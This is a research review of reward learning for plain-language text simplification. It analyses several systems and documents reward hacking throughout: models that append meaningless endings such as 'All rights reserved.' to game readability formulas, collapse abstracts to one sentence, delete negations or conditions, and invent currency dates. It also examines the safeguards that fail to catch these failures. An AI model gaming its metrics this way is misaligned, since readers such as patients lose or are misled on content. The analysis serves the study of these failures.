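TESLEA did well on scores that were not used in training. Its SARI was 0.40, against 0.39 for imitation alone, and its word overlap with the human summaries was about the same. It also had the best results on BARTScore, which uses a BART model to estimate how probable one text is given another. One variant, the faithfulness score, measures how probable the output is given the source, and TESLEA got 0.366 where imitation alone got 0.137. This is decent evidence against wholesale invention but little evidence about omission, because a short output that repeats one safe point from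 the abstract can be very probable given that abstract.

### What the experts' ratings show

Three domain experts rated 51 of TESLEA's paragraphs on a scale of 1 to 5. Each expert rated 34 of the paragraphs, shown next to their sources, so that every paragraph had two raters.

| Quality | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Fluency: free of errors that make it hard to read | 4.34 |
| Coherence: sentences follow in a logical order | 4.24 |
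| Informativeness: captures the source's important ideas | 3.79 |
| Factuality: states only what the source supports | 3.78 |
| Adequacy: same meaning, nothing important missing or added | 3.76 |

The three qualities that depend on content scored about half a point lower than the two that depend on style, as one would expect if the model writes smoothly but leaves things out. But the experts rated only TESLEA, with no human summaries or unrewarded outputs for comparison, so it's unclear whether a rating of 3.8 is good. The experts also disagreed quite often, and one pair agreed on informativeness only 53 percent of the time.

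Phatak and colleagues then checked whether automatic scores correlated with these ratings. For informativeness, the highest correlation was 0.18, from a word-overlap score called ROUGE-1. The correlation was 0.09 for SARI and 0.08 for BARTScore. For adequacy, no correlation exceeded 0.07. With 51 paragraphs, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be unlikely to arise by chance, so these results don't show that any of these scores detects missing content. BARTScore correlated better with factuality, at 0.38. Phatak and colleagues conclude from BARTScore's overall performance that TESLEA conveys the essential information in the source, but that conclusion depends on informativeness and adequacy, and BARTScore hardly correlates with either. They didn't test how any of the three training rewards correlated with the ratings.

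Some outputs also contained false statements. The most common was that "the evidence is current up to" some date, when the abstract gave no such date. A reader who believes it may think an old review covers recent trials. Phatak and colleagues trace the error to the training data, in which Cochrane's plain-language summaries often state how current the evidence is and the abstracts don't. A model that imitates the summaries learns to include the statement and has to make up the date.

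### Is this reward hacking?

The case for reward hacking is that TESLEA wrote text more than a grade level easier than the human summaries and half as long. The reward kept rising, without limit, as the text's grade level fell below the human summary's. It also did not penalize the model for dropping source content that the human summary lacked. If the model learned to omit difficult material, this reward would have encouraged it.

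However, most of the shortening happened without the rewards. In the 50-item sample, BART-UL averaged 145 tokens and the imitation-only model 144, so the rewards can account for only 12 to 14 tokens, about 9 percent. TESLEA's FKGL in that sample was only a quarter of a grade below the imitation-only model's. On the full test set the gap was 1.6 grades, and the article doesn't explain why it was so much larger.

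The choice of starting model may explain part of the larger gap. Phatak's thesis reports two other versions of the system, which started from BART models that hadn't been trained on XSum's one-sentence news summaries. Their outputs scored 13.23 and 13.48, slightly harder than the human summaries, so the same rewards didn't reliably push a model below the human grade. Phatak describes the imitation-only model as BART-large, but the thesis doesn't make clear whether that means the plain version or the XSum version. If it means the plain version, its grade of 13.45 is almost identical to the 13.48 that the plain version reached with rewards, and the drop to 11.84 needed the XSum training. If it means the XSum version, the rewards account for the 1.6-grade drop.

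The invented dates are also weak evidence of reward hacking, because a model can learn to produce them through imitation alone. The similarity reward may have made the problem slightly worse. If the human summary includes a sentence with a date, an output that also has one probably has a slightly more similar vector, and the reward is computed without comparing the output to the abstract.

Reward hacking is therefore plausible in TESLEA but has not been demonstrated. An obvious test would be to train the same starting model several times, leaving out a different reward each time, and have experts check all the results for omissions. Phatak and colleagues did not do this. They did acknowledge that false statements made some outputs less factual and informative, and they called for rewards that account for both qualities.

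### The objection to rewarding common words

Rahman, Irbaz and colleagues (2024), in *Health Text Simplification*, built on TESLEA to simplify patient education about digestive cancers but left out the frequency reward because it penalises rare words that are medically important. A patient who will hear "polyp" from a doctor needs to learn that word, even if it is rare in ordinary English.

Their training data includes 31 web pages from three American health organisations, which two nurse oncologists and a nurse practitioner simplified sentence by sentence. In one source sentence, screening can find "precancerous polyps", which are defined between dashes. The simplified version mentions growths in the colon or rectum before naming them, and puts their removal in a second sentence. This lowers the FKGL from 10.7 to 5.2 while keeping the technical term.

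This objection applies less to TESLEA's version of the reward than to a plain average of word frequencies. Keeping a term doesn't directly lower the score, because the term counts as neither inserted nor deleted. But deleting it can still raise the score, and introducing a technical name that the source didn't use can lower it. So the objection still holds for medical writers' practice of naming a thing and then explaining it, though Rahman and colleagues didn't test it by training with and without the reward.

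### How the replacement reward fared

Rahman and colleagues kept a reading-grade reward, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

$$R_{\text{FKGL}} = \text{sigmoid}\left(\frac{6.5 - \text{FKGL}(y)}{6.5}\right)$$

They paired it with one of two other scores. The first was embedding similarity, this time between the output and the source, which gives source content at least some protection. The second, which was new, was a trained classifier's estimate of the probability that a text was a simplified version rather than an original. The classifier learned from the nurses' sentence pairs and was right 75.1 percent of the time on the development set. Rahman and colleagues combined the two scores with a harmonic mean, which stays low if either score is low. They had tried weighted averages like TESLEA's and found them less effective and inconsistent.

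They used PPO with a KL constraint to train versions of Llama, Meta's family of open models, on 1,000 cancer web pages that nobody had simplified. They tested the models on 528 held-out sentences. The source sentences had an average FKGL of 8.11, and the nurses' versions averaged 7.65. ROUGE here measures the longest sequence of words that the output shares with the reference.

| Model and training | SARI | ROUGE | FKGL |
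|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B), no extra training | 25.15 | 0.46 | 8.96 |
| Imitation of the nurses | 52.04 | 0.61 | 6.30 |
| Reward: grade and similarity | 20.44 | 0.32 | 7.38 |
| Reward: grade and classifier | 55.01 | 0.80 | 8.24 |
| Llama 2 (7B), imitation of other medical texts | 35.15 | 0.64 | 8.49 |
| The same, then grade and similarity | 45.71 | 0.78 | 7.50 |
| The same, then grade and classifier | 74.41 | 0.89 | 7.74 |

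The classifier reward clearly beat the similarity reward on SARI and ROUGE. For Llama 3, the TESLEA-like combination of grade and similarity rewards lowered FKGL by 1.6 but worsened both overlap scores. This looks more like reward hacking than anything in TESLEA's own results. However, good rewording also lowers overlap scores, no human rated these outputs, and the same reward improved Llama 2 on every measure in the table.

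With the classifier reward, Llama 3's outputs ended up at grade 8.24, slightly harder than the sources they were meant to simplify. The formula partly explains this, because going from grade 8.24 down to 6.5 raises the reading-grade score only from 0.43 to 0.50, while the classifier's score can range from 0 to 1. The model could therefore gain much more reward by resembling the nurses' style than by lowering the reading grade.

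The nurses mostly left sentences alone. They kept 88.6 percent of the source's words, and the best Llama 2 model kept 90.7 percent. On pages from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the nurses kept 92.1 percent and the model kept 98.2 percent. When references are this close to their sources, a model can get high overlap scores by hardly editing.

Three nurse practitioners who hadn't written the simplifications compared this model's output with the human versions for 104 sentences, without knowing which was which. On meaning, they judged both versions good in 84 percent of comparisons and preferred each equally often in the rest. On ease of understanding, they preferred the human version in 22.4 percent and the model's in 10.6 percent. OpenAI's GPT-4, prompted without this training, replaced about half of the words. The reviewers found its text easier than the human version more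 often than the reverse (51.3 percent against 37.5), but on meaning they preferred the human version in 55.1 percent of comparisons and GPT-4's in 9.9 percent. The model trained with the classifier reward preserved meaning largely by changing very little. That is safer for a cancer patient than omitting a warning, but it leaves more of the original difficulty in place.

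## Scientific abstracts: shorter sentences and stray endings

Tanprasert and Kauchak lowered reading grades by adding full stops to finished text. In *Science out of its Ivory Tower*, Wang, Clark and colleagues (2024) saw a language model learn a similar trick while they trained it to rewrite scientific abstracts for people without a college degree. Some versions learned to end a rewrite with a phrase such as "All rights reserved.", which gives the reader no useful information but counts as a very short sentence.

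Wang and colleagues used 3,430 abstracts from PNAS, a US journal that covers most of the sciences. Each was paired with a "significance statement" that the paper's authors had written for scientists in other fields. They used 3,030 pairs for training, 200 for choosing settings and 200 for testing. The statements are poor examples of simple writing because their average ARI is 18.1, compared with 18.9 for the abstracts, and their words are slightly longer and rarer. A model that imitates them can learn to write shorter sentences, but it learns little about replacing jargon.

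Wang and colleagues started with Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google that had already been trained to imitate the statements. Its rewrites had an ARI of 15.5, which is still college level. They then used PPO to lower the grade.

### Two rewards without a score for meaning

They compared two kinds of reward. One was ARI alone, with lower grades earning more. The other was a weighted pair of word frequency and average sentence length:

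$$r(y) = 4.0\cdot\text{Freq}(y) - w\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}}$$

The reported models use $w$ values of 0.05, 0.08, 0.1 and 0.2. Neither reward compares the rewrite with the abstract or the significance statement. Only the KL penalty discourages the model from writing about something else.

The frequency score is the natural logarithm of a word's count per billion words of English Wikipedia. "Big" scores 11.8 and "colossal" 7.3, so "big" is about 90 times as common. For words outside the 100,000 most common, a small statistical model estimates the frequency from the word's length and spelling.

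Wang and colleagues also subtracted 10 from the score and set negative results to zero. The journal version of *Science out of its Ivory Tower* (Wang, Clark and colleagues, 2025) applies this step to each word's estimated score, while their shorter conference paper applies it to the average over the whole output. If the program did it word by word, "colossal" and every rarer word scored zero, so the model gained nothing by replacing an obscure term with an uncommon one. If the program used the average, the cut-off hardly mattered, because averages were around 12.

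The reward splits readability into two parts to control how much sentence length counts. Under ARI, cutting one word from the average sentence raises the reward as much as shortening the average word by a tenth of a character. The starting model could already shorten sentences, so this was the easier way to raise the reward. With the weighted pair at $w = 0.2$, the same cut raises the reward only as much as using words that are about 5 percent more common, or a little over 1 percent more common at $w = 0.05$.

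### What the models learned to exploit

In pilot runs with ARI as the only reward, the model often compressed the abstract far too much, sometimes to a single sentence. ARI does not directly depend on a text's length, but a model that keeps only the easiest of five sentences gets that sentence's grade. A one-sentence abstract has almost certainly lost content that a reader needs, though Wang and colleagues mention these runs only in a footnote, without examples or scores.

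The stray endings are better documented. Take a rewrite of 100 words in five sentences and add "All rights reserved." at the end:

$$\frac{100}{5} = 20 \qquad\longrightarrow\qquad \frac{103}{6} = 17.2$$

ARI adds half a grade for each word in the average sentence, so the three-word ending shortens that average and lowers the grade by about 1.4. The added words average 5.7 letters, and if the rest of the text averages 5.2, their length raises the grade by only 0.06.

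The same ending lowers the grade level more when the text is shorter. Adding it to a single sentence of 20 words reduces the average sentence length to 11.5 words, which lowers the score by 4.3 grades before accounting for word length. A model that already wrote only one sentence would therefore gain even more from a stray ending, although Wang and colleagues don't report outputs that combined the two.

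One stray ending, "(PsycINFO Database Record)", is a label from a psychology database and already appeared in some of the starting model's rewrites. It doesn't occur in the PNAS pairs, so Gemma probably picked it up from earlier training data. Reinforcement learning made it more common, adding it to rewrites that had lacked it. Two others, "(show more)" and "All rights reserved.", appeared only after reinforcement learning. The share of outputs with such endings grew steadily during training.

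When Wang and colleagues raised $w$ to 0.5 in pilot runs, the stray endings appeared within the first few hundred steps and training collapsed. Other runs on ARI often failed in the same way. This is consistent with ARI's coefficient for sentence length, which is also 0.5, though the second term in each reward is on a different scale.

This is demonstrated reward hacking. The stray endings raise the reward without helping readers. More training produces more of them, and they appear sooner when sentence length is weighted more heavily. But Wang and colleagues give no counts, so it's hard to say how common the endings were at any stage. Meaning is lost later in the same runs, when quality deteriorates rapidly, since the endings themselves don't remove any content. According to an informal look at the outputs, over-trained versions sometimes produced very short or heavily hedged statements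 that the abstract didn't support.

To explain why they needed a KL penalty, Wang and colleagues describe a hypothetical exploit in which a model writes "is is is" because "is" is a very common word. They looked for repetition in their hand checks and found none.

The May 2025 conference paper by Wang, Clark and colleagues, *Improving scholarship accessibility with reinforcement learning*, reports the stray endings and the collapse at 0.5 but leaves out the one-sentence summaries. It adds that other settings for the ARI reward gave similar results, so the reward's instability was probably not due to one unlucky choice of settings. The July 2025 journal version has the same numbers as the April revision of the preprint, but its conclusion now calls average sentence length a "blunt proxy" for complex grammar and suggests measuring the distance between grammatically linked words instead.

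### The reported results

The table shows averages over the 200 test abstracts. BERTScore compares each rewrite with the significance statement, not with the abstract.

| Training | Weight $w$ | ARI | FKGL | Words per sentence | Word frequency | SARI | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only (starting model) | – | 15.5 | 16.5 | 20.6 | 11.9 | 39.1 | 0.64 |
| ARI reward | – | 12.6 | 14.3 | 16.4 | 12.0 | 40.1 | 0.64 |
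| Frequency and length | 0.05 | 13.5 | 14.8 | 21.0 | 12.7 | 39.8 | 0.62 |
| Frequency and length | 0.08 | 13.7 | 14.9 | 20.2 | 12.5 | 40.4 | 0.64 |
| Frequency and length | 0.1 | 13.3 | 14.7 | 19.3 | 12.4 | 40.3 | 0.64 |
| Frequency and length | 0.2 | 12.5 | 14.0 | 17.7 | 12.4 | 39.8 | 0.63 |

(In discussing the best model, the text of the paper swaps the two weights and gives sentence length the 4.0. The table has them the right way round.)

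The model trained with ARI as its reward and the one trained with the best weighted pair reached almost the same grade, but the ARI model did so mostly by shortening sentences. It cut 4.2 words from the average sentence, which lowered the grade by 2.1, and about 0.2 characters from the average word, which lowered it by roughly 0.9. With the best pair, shorter sentences and shorter words each lowered the grade by about 1.4. Wang and colleagues' claim that the weighted pair works mostly through easier words is clearly true at $w = 0.05$, where sentences got slightly longer, but only half true of their best model.

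The trained models did use more basic words. Wang and colleagues checked the rewrites against a list of 1,517 basic words that the broadcaster Voice of America uses for learners of English. For every 100 words not on the list, the starting model used 77 that were on it, the ARI-trained model 84 and the models trained on the pair about 100. The reward did not use the list, so this is better evidence of the change than the frequency score, though a model that favours common words will nearly always do well on such a list.

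Wang and colleagues describe the best model's rewrites as high school level, which is correct by ARI. But the same rewrites have an FKGL score of 14.0, which is the start of college on the scale given in the paper.

BERTScore stayed between 0.62 and 0.64 for every model, with a spread of 0.05 to 0.06 between individual texts. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that the rewrites were probably faithful. The evidence is weak because even a complete and accurate rewrite can only loosely match a significance statement, which differs a lot from its abstract in what it covers. As with TESLEA's similarity reward, findings that the human-written text leaves out don't count toward the score. The score also didn't distinguish a model trained on ARI from one trained without a readability reward.

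The one visible drop, to 0.62 at $w = 0.05$, may be real. It's about three times its standard error if we treat the two sets of rewrites as independent, although rounding makes that uncertain. Wang and colleagues found no significant worsening, but the paper's text describes a one-tailed test for improvement, which couldn't have detected a decline. The table's caption instead describes a two-tailed test.

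Wang and colleagues classified every token in the rewrites to study which words training had changed. If their token totals cover the 200 test abstracts, the ARI-trained model wrote about 193 tokens per abstract, and the models trained on the pair of rewards wrote between 127 and 154. So the reward meant to encourage easier words also went with much shorter texts. Wang and colleagues found that these rewrites were often shorter but more complete than the starting model's, which tended to dwell on a study's implications and could run into the length limit. Cutting repeated claims about importance would be an improvement, but we can't tell from the token counts whether the models also cut anything else.

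In the same analysis, the models trained on the pair diverged most from the starting model near the end of a text. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models were trimming redundant material there. But stray endings would produce the same pattern, because "All rights reserved." comes at the end and the starting model would rarely have generated it.

Stray endings also make the grades in the table harder to trust. In the hand check, they appeared in rewrites from the models trained on the pair but not in those from the reported ARI-trained model. Wang and colleagues do not report grades with the endings removed. The best pair leads by 0.1 of a grade, and if an ending is worth 1.4 grades, one affected rewrite in fourteen would account for that lead.

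### How the safeguards worked

The KL penalty was adaptive. Its weight $\beta$ started at 0.2 and rose or fell depending on whether the model had drifted more or less than a target of 8 nats, a unit of difference between probability distributions:

$$\beta_{\text{new}} = \beta\left(1 + 0.01\cdot\text{clip}\left(\frac{\text{KL} - 8}{8},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right)\right)$$

The "clip" keeps the fraction between −0.2 and 0.2, so one update changes $\beta$ by at most 0.2 percent. Wang and colleagues also kept $\beta$ between 0.15 and 0.25. $\beta$ therefore needs more than 100 updates to rise from 0.20 to 0.25, and it can't rise further no matter how far the model drifts.

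We can estimate how well such a penalty holds back a stray ending. In theory, the policy with the best penalised reward makes a text with reward $r_1$ more likely relative to one with reward $r_2$ by a factor of

$$\exp\left(\frac{r_1 - r_2}{\beta}\right)$$

Here the two texts are the same 100-word rewrite with and without "All rights reserved." The estimate assumes that the ending leaves the average word frequency unchanged, that the program sums the penalty over the whole text, and that training reaches the best policy.

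| Weight $w$ | Reward gained from the ending | Factor at $\beta = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.14 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 0.57 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 1.42 | about 1,200 |

If the starting model added the ending to one rewrite in a thousand, the trained model would add it to just under 2 percent of rewrites at $w = 0.2$ and about half at $w = 0.5$. Raising $\beta$ to 0.25 would still leave a factor of almost 300 at $w = 0.5$. This steep increase with $w$ probably explains why moderate weights gave usable models and 0.5 did not, although none of the experiments isolated the KL penalty's effect.

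A second safeguard dealt with rewrites that never finished. The model could write at most 241 tokens, the length of the longest significance statement in the training data, and a rewrite that hit the limit without an end-of-text marker got a fixed low score. This removes the reward for running on, a problem that Ayguadé Domingo and colleagues handled with a length penalty. It didn't fully work for the ARI-trained model, whose rewrites often remained unfinished. The safeguard may also have encouraged stray endings. "All rights reserved." tends to come last on web pages, so a model penalized for not finishing might learn to end with such phrases, though this is a guess that nobody has tested.

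Wang and colleagues also computed the average word frequency of each sentence and then the standard deviation of those averages within a text. A standard deviation above about 0.6 was a warning sign that stray endings were starting to accumulate. A sentence of two or three words can easily have an average far from the others because it has so few words. In an invented example, five ordinary sentences with averages of 12.2, 12.3, 12.4, 12.5 and 12.6 have a standard deviation of 0.14. Adding a short ending with an average of 10.5 raises it to 0.72.

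This sign takes little compute and needs no human reader, but it detects only one kind of failure. It would miss a missing result, or an ending whose words are about as common as the rest of the text. An abstract collapsed to one sentence would be scored as perfectly safe, because its standard deviation is zero. Wang and colleagues also tried adding the measure to the reward, with limited success. They suspected that the signal was too indirect for the model to learn from. Even if it had worked, they would have lost the measure as a warning sign, because the model would have been trained on it.

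### Stopping before the collapse

The main protection was choosing when to stop training. The reading grade on the validation abstracts often levelled off and then fell quickly again, usually as the standard deviation surged. Wang and colleagues took this second fall as a sign that the model was giving up quality and relevance for a better grade. They ran each kind of training several times and reported a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from just before the second fall, chosen for its balance of reading grade and closeness in meaning.

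Watching a run and stopping it by hand is a sensible way to get a usable model, but it makes the table a poor guide to what each reward does if training continues. Wang and colleagues don't say how many runs they did or how much the results varied between them. A developer who repeated the training once with the same weights could easily end up with a worse model.

The ARI-trained model is the clearest case. Its reported rewrites had no stray endings, but the endings were frequent in other ARI runs, and later checkpoints often had similar problems. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the checkpoint they reported "happens to miss this characteristic". A reader who saw just the table and the hand check would conclude that only the ARI reward avoided stray endings.

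Stopping early also assumes that the outputs are free of the problem for some time before the collapse. Since the stray endings increased steadily, they were probably already appearing more often by the chosen checkpoints. A gradual loss of detail, with no surge in either measure, would have given no signal to stop. Detecting it would have depended on the check on meaning at this stage, and if that check was BERTScore, as in the final evaluation, it could barely distinguish the models.

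### What ten abstracts can establish

Wang and colleagues read ten of the 200 test rewrites (5 percent) from each model trained by reinforcement learning. Three of the ten abstracts were from biology, and the other seven each came from a different field. The raters were three of the paper's own authors: a librarian, a computational linguist and an information scientist. They graded language, completeness and faithfulness as good, acceptable or poor, and found no invented claims.

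Ten texts are enough to notice a fault that affects most rewrites, such as a collapse to one sentence, but not to rule out a less common one. If one rewrite in twenty contained a false claim, a random sample of ten would miss it 60 percent of the time. Even if none of the ten contained a false claim, the true rate could be as high as 26 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Reading ten rewrites from each of five models helps somewhat, but all fifty were based on the same ten abstracts.

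The grading scale was also too coarse to catch small omissions. A rewrite counted as complete if it covered the context, purpose, main findings and conclusions without breaking off, so it could lose a dose or a condition and still get the top grade. Wang and colleagues rated texts with a stray ending as acceptable because they judged that such endings hardly affect readability. That's fair for human readers, who will skip "All rights reserved," but the effect on the readability score is much larger. They acknowledge that they should have measured how often the raters agreed on language and completeness.

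Faithfulness was the hardest to judge, because the raters weren't specialists in most of the fields. One abstract concerned Hv1, a protein that forms a channel in cell membranes. It said that at high concentrations zinc also binds to a second site and inhibits "the outward movement of the voltage sensor". The model wrote, "At high levels, it also prevents the channel's parts from moving." The rewrite is much easier to read and keeps the basic cause and effect. But it omits "outward", so it claims too much if zinc doesn't inhibit inward movement. The raters couldn't tell whether the omission made the sentence false.

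Besides dropping "outward", the simplified version omits the second binding site, reduces the voltage sensor to unspecified "parts", and changes "inhibits" to "prevents", which suggests that the movement stops completely. Most lay readers probably don't need the direction of the movement, but someone trying to understand how zinc affects the channel does, so for that reader omitting it is content loss.

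The original sentence is at grade 11.6 on the ARI formula, counting letters and digits, and the rewrite is at 6.3. Average word length is almost the same in both, so the improvement comes from halving the sentence. Putting "outward" back at the end would raise the rewrite to 7.7. That increase of 1.4 grades in one sentence is about as large as the improvement a meaningless ending brings to the whole 100-word text.

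Wang and colleagues resolved such cases by asking whether the meaning was close enough for a general audience. They published all the rewrites, including those from partway through training, and asked specialists to check them.

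## Document editing: deletion and the embedding check

Wang and colleagues trained on rewards that never compared the rewrite with its source. Parkar, Marimuthu and colleagues (2026), in *RLDE*, added such a comparison to a program that edits whole documents. The program loses reward if an edit changes a paragraph's embedding too much. They report that the program preserved 93 percent of the meaning with this penalty and 62 percent without it. The deletion they describe is well documented, but both percentages are cosine similarities, which often barely change when an edit drops a "not" or alters a number.

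RLDE edits one paragraph at a time. A fixed rule selects the paragraph with the worst mix of grammar errors and low reading ease. The editor then goes through its sentences and chooses whether to insert, delete or replace words in each one or leave it alone. A separate network selects which words to edit, at most five tokens at once, and BART supplies any new words. Both stay fixed during reinforcement learning, so PPO trains only the choice of action. The training texts are essays by learners of English from BEA-2019, a grammar correction dataset, but the reward doesn't use the dataset's corrections.

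After each edit, the program computes

$$R = 0.40\,R_{\text{read}} + 0.35\,R_{\text{ppl}} + 0.25\,R_{\text{gram}} - 2.0\,P_{\text{sem}} - 1.5\,P_{\text{len}}$$

The first term is the gain in Flesch Reading Ease. The second is the fall in perplexity, which measures how badly another language model (here GPT-2) predicts the text. The third is the gain on a rule-based grammar score. The last two penalize lost meaning and lost length.

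### Why deletion raises the score

Deleting words from a sentence always lowers the words per sentence, and it lowers the syllables per word if the deleted words have more syllables than average. The table shows scores for an invented instruction, "Do not take this medicine unless you have eaten," alone and as part of a 60-word paragraph with five sentences and 90 syllables.

| Edit | Reading ease, sentence alone | Reading ease, paragraph | Paragraph length kept |
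|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.5 | 67.8 | 100% |
| Delete "not" | 71.8 | 67.2 | 98% |
| Delete "unless you have eaten" | 83.3 | 68.6 | 93% |

Deleting "not" reverses the instruction but lowers the readability score, because "not" is short and the remaining words are longer on average. Deleting the condition raises the score, but a patient who follows the new version never takes the medicine. The perplexity term may also reward deleting names, figures and technical terms, because they are hard to predict.

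### The two penalties

Write $P_t$ for the paragraph before an edit and $P_{t+1}$ for the paragraph after it. The penalties are

$$P_{\text{sem}} = \max\bigl(0,\; 0.85 - \cos(P_t, P_{t+1})\bigr), \qquad P_{\text{len}} = \max\left(0,\; 0.80 - \frac{|P_{t+1}|}{|P_t|}\right)$$

The cosine comes from Sentence-BERT, a family of encoders. An edit loses 0.2 points if it lowers the cosine to 0.75 and none if it leaves the cosine at 0.86.

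The length penalty can rarely apply, because an edit removes at most five tokens and so can bring the ratio below 0.80 only in a paragraph of fewer than 25 tokens. The average paragraph in the test essays has about 65 tokens. Nine deletions of five tokens each could shrink it to 20 without a length penalty at any step, and the editing limits allow about nine deletions if the program selects the same paragraph three times.

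Small losses of meaning can accumulate in the same way, because the check compares each new version only with the previous one. A cosine similarity of 0.85 corresponds to an angle of about 32 degrees. In the worst case, two such steps in the same direction would lower the paragraph's cosine similarity to the original to 0.45 without any penalty. Comparing each version with the original paragraph would prevent this.

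It's also unclear whether the program used the semantic formula as printed. In an example from Parkar and colleagues, deleting "very" from "very extremely bad" incurs a 0.01-point penalty for lost meaning. For the formula to give that penalty, the cosine similarity would have to be just below 0.85, which is hard to believe for such a small change. If the program penalized every drop in similarity, the penalty would be much stricter than the threshold suggests.

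### What happened without the semantic penalty

With the full reward, average reading ease rose from 49.8 to 59.4 and perplexity fell from 63.7 to 39.8. Parkar and colleagues also trained versions with parts of the reward removed. In the table, agreement with human corrections is the $F_{0.5}$ score, which combines precision and recall, with more weight on precision. Parkar and colleagues report length for only two of the versions.

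| Reward | Gain in reading ease | Embedding similarity | Length kept | Agreement with human corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 10.1 | 0.93 | 97% | 49.3 |
| No readability term | 2.4 | 0.95 | – | 48.1 |
| No grammar term | 11.2 | 0.88 | – | 29.4 |
| No semantic penalty | 14.2 | 0.62 | 55% | 21.2 |

This is a demonstrated case of reward hacking. Without the semantic penalty, the editor made the text score higher on reading ease by deleting 45 percent of it, and its edits agreed much less with human corrections. The reward didn't use those corrections, so this evidence doesn't depend on embeddings. Parkar and colleagues don't make clear whether the length penalty was still active in this version, but it would have made little difference for most paragraphs.

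The 93 percent is much weaker evidence that the full reward preserves meaning. Parkar and colleagues cite their section 4.4 as proof, but that section describes how the program represents a document to the policy. The comparison appears later, in a column labelled "SBERT Semantic", and they give no other formula for the percentage. So the figure is almost certainly an average cosine of 0.93, from the same kind of measure that the penalty uses. Training discouraged low values of this measure, so a high value afterwards shows that the penalty affected the score it was designed to protect, but it doesn't mean that a reader could recover 93 percent of the facts.

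### The human ratings

Three raters, all postdoctoral researchers or linguists, compared four versions of each of 200 paragraphs without knowing which system had produced them. Equal numbers of paragraphs came from beginner, intermediate, advanced and native writers. Every rater scored all 800 texts, a better design than those used to evaluate TESLEA or the scientific abstracts. In the table, GECToR is a grammar-correction system trained on human corrections, and GPT-4 is the June 2023 version.

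| Version | Meaning preserved, out of 5 | Unnecessary edits | Embedding similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0 | – | 1.00 |
| GECToR | 4.8 | 18.5% | 0.96 |
| GPT-4 | 4.5 | 22.1% | 0.95 |
| RLDE | 4.9 | 12.4% | 0.93 |

These ratings are the best evidence that RLDE's edits usually preserve meaning. They also cast doubt on the embedding score, because the raters ranked RLDE first of the three systems on meaning and the embedding score ranked it last. The comparison isn't exact, since the raters judged 200 of the 1,000 paragraphs that the embedding scores cover.

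The raters didn't see the version without the semantic penalty, so the ratings can't establish that the penalty preserved the meaning. RLDE might have scored well because it changes little. It edits at most five tokens at a time and keeps 97 percent of the length, and an unedited text gets a perfect 5.0 for meaning. Student essays also contain few statements as consequential as a dosage, so a high average on them is weak evidence about medical leaflets. Parkar and colleagues say in one place that the individual ratings are openly accessible and in another that they are available on request.

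### Was an earlier system guilty of catastrophic deletion?

Parkar and colleagues present their penalty as a fix for a failure in earlier work. They list a 2022 system by Yanamoto and colleagues as unsupervised and based on SARI, and say it gamed a readability score by deleting text. They also cite it when describing editors that inflate Flesch Reading Ease and destroy a document's meaning.

The 2022 paper doesn't support this. Yanamoto, Ikawa and colleagues (2022), in *Controllable Text Simplification with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, first trained a model to imitate 394,300 pairs of sentences from Newsela, with the target school grade attached to each source. They then used reinforcement learning with a reward based on the squared error

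$$e = (g - \hat g)^2$$

Here $g$ is the target grade and $\hat g$ is the output's grade as estimated by a BERT model trained on Newsela's grade labels. They rescaled the error so that the smallest error gave a reward of 0.5 and the largest gave −0.5. The reward doesn't use Flesch Reading Ease, and they used SARI only to select and evaluate models. A sentence far easier than its target gets a lower reward, so the model can't keep increasing its reward by deleting more.

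The table shows the effect of the reward. Five crowd workers rated meaning on a four-point scale for 100 sentences. They also ranked the outputs and the human reference by simplicity, and a rank difference near zero means the output was about as simple as the reference.

| Training | SARI | Meaning | Difference in simplicity rank | Average error in grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation with target grade | 41.10 | 2.32 | 0.087 | 1.15 |
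| The same, with word difficulty | 41.50 | 2.34 | 0.030 | 1.09 |
| The same as the first, with the reward | 41.96 | 2.08 | −0.013 | 0.98 |

The drop in rated meaning, from 2.32 to 2.08, is statistically significant. Yanamoto and colleagues acknowledge the drop and say the model tends to shorten sentences by removing content. The model rewrote a sentence about coal, oil and gas producing greenhouse gases that heat the Earth and change the climate as "The burning of oil and gas makes the Earth warm." This leaves out coal, climate change, and the greenhouse gases through which the burning causes the warming.

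This is content loss, but hardly a collapse. The outputs had an average estimated grade of 4.73, close to the human references' 4.84. The references also omit content, and in 44 percent of them the editors had dropped more than half of the source's words. Parkar and colleagues are right that the 2022 reward contained no check on meaning. It could plausibly cause worse deletion with longer training, but the 2022 paper doesn't report this. The best evidence for catastrophic deletion is Parkar and colleagues' own experiment without the semantic penalty.

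### Small edits that change the meaning

The semantic penalty can protect meaning only if harmful edits lower the cosine similarity more than harmless ones do. Researchers have tested this by changing a sentence's meaning and comparing its cosine similarity to the original with that of a faithful paraphrase.

In *Sentence Smith*, Li, Michail and colleagues (2025) converted sentences into graphs of who does what to whom, changed one element of each graph and generated a new sentence from the changed graph. Two people checked 200 of these sentences and found that the meaning had changed in at least 98 percent. Li and colleagues then tested 29 embedding models. The table shows how often a changed sentence scored at least as close to the original as a true paraphrase did.

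| Change | Altered sentence scored as high or higher |
|---|---|
| Word replaced by its opposite | 31.0% |
| Negation | 29.2% |
| Roles swapped ("the tiger bites the snake") | 20.8% |
| Detail removed | 10.3% |
| Word replaced by a broader one | 8.7% |

The figure for removed details doesn't show that the models are good at detecting omissions, because Li and colleagues kept only altered sentences that another model judged to contradict the original. Most omissions don't contradict the original. For example, "Take one tablet daily" is compatible with "Take one tablet daily with food", so the test would have excluded that pair. RLDE represents documents with the encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2. Li and colleagues didn't test it, but all-MiniLM-L12-v2, a larger model from the same family, ranked 17th of the 29 models they tested.

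*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) gives an example of encoders handling negation badly. People rated "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" as almost identical in meaning, at 0.96 out of 1. Eight of nine encoders put the first sentence closer to its own negation than to this paraphrase, and the ninth gave both a score of 0.95. Across a larger set, negated pairs scored between 0.6 and 1 on every model. The encoders did have some sensitivity to negation. Where people rated a pair of sentences above 0.8, the encoders scored the paraphrase as closer than the negation 77 percent of the time.

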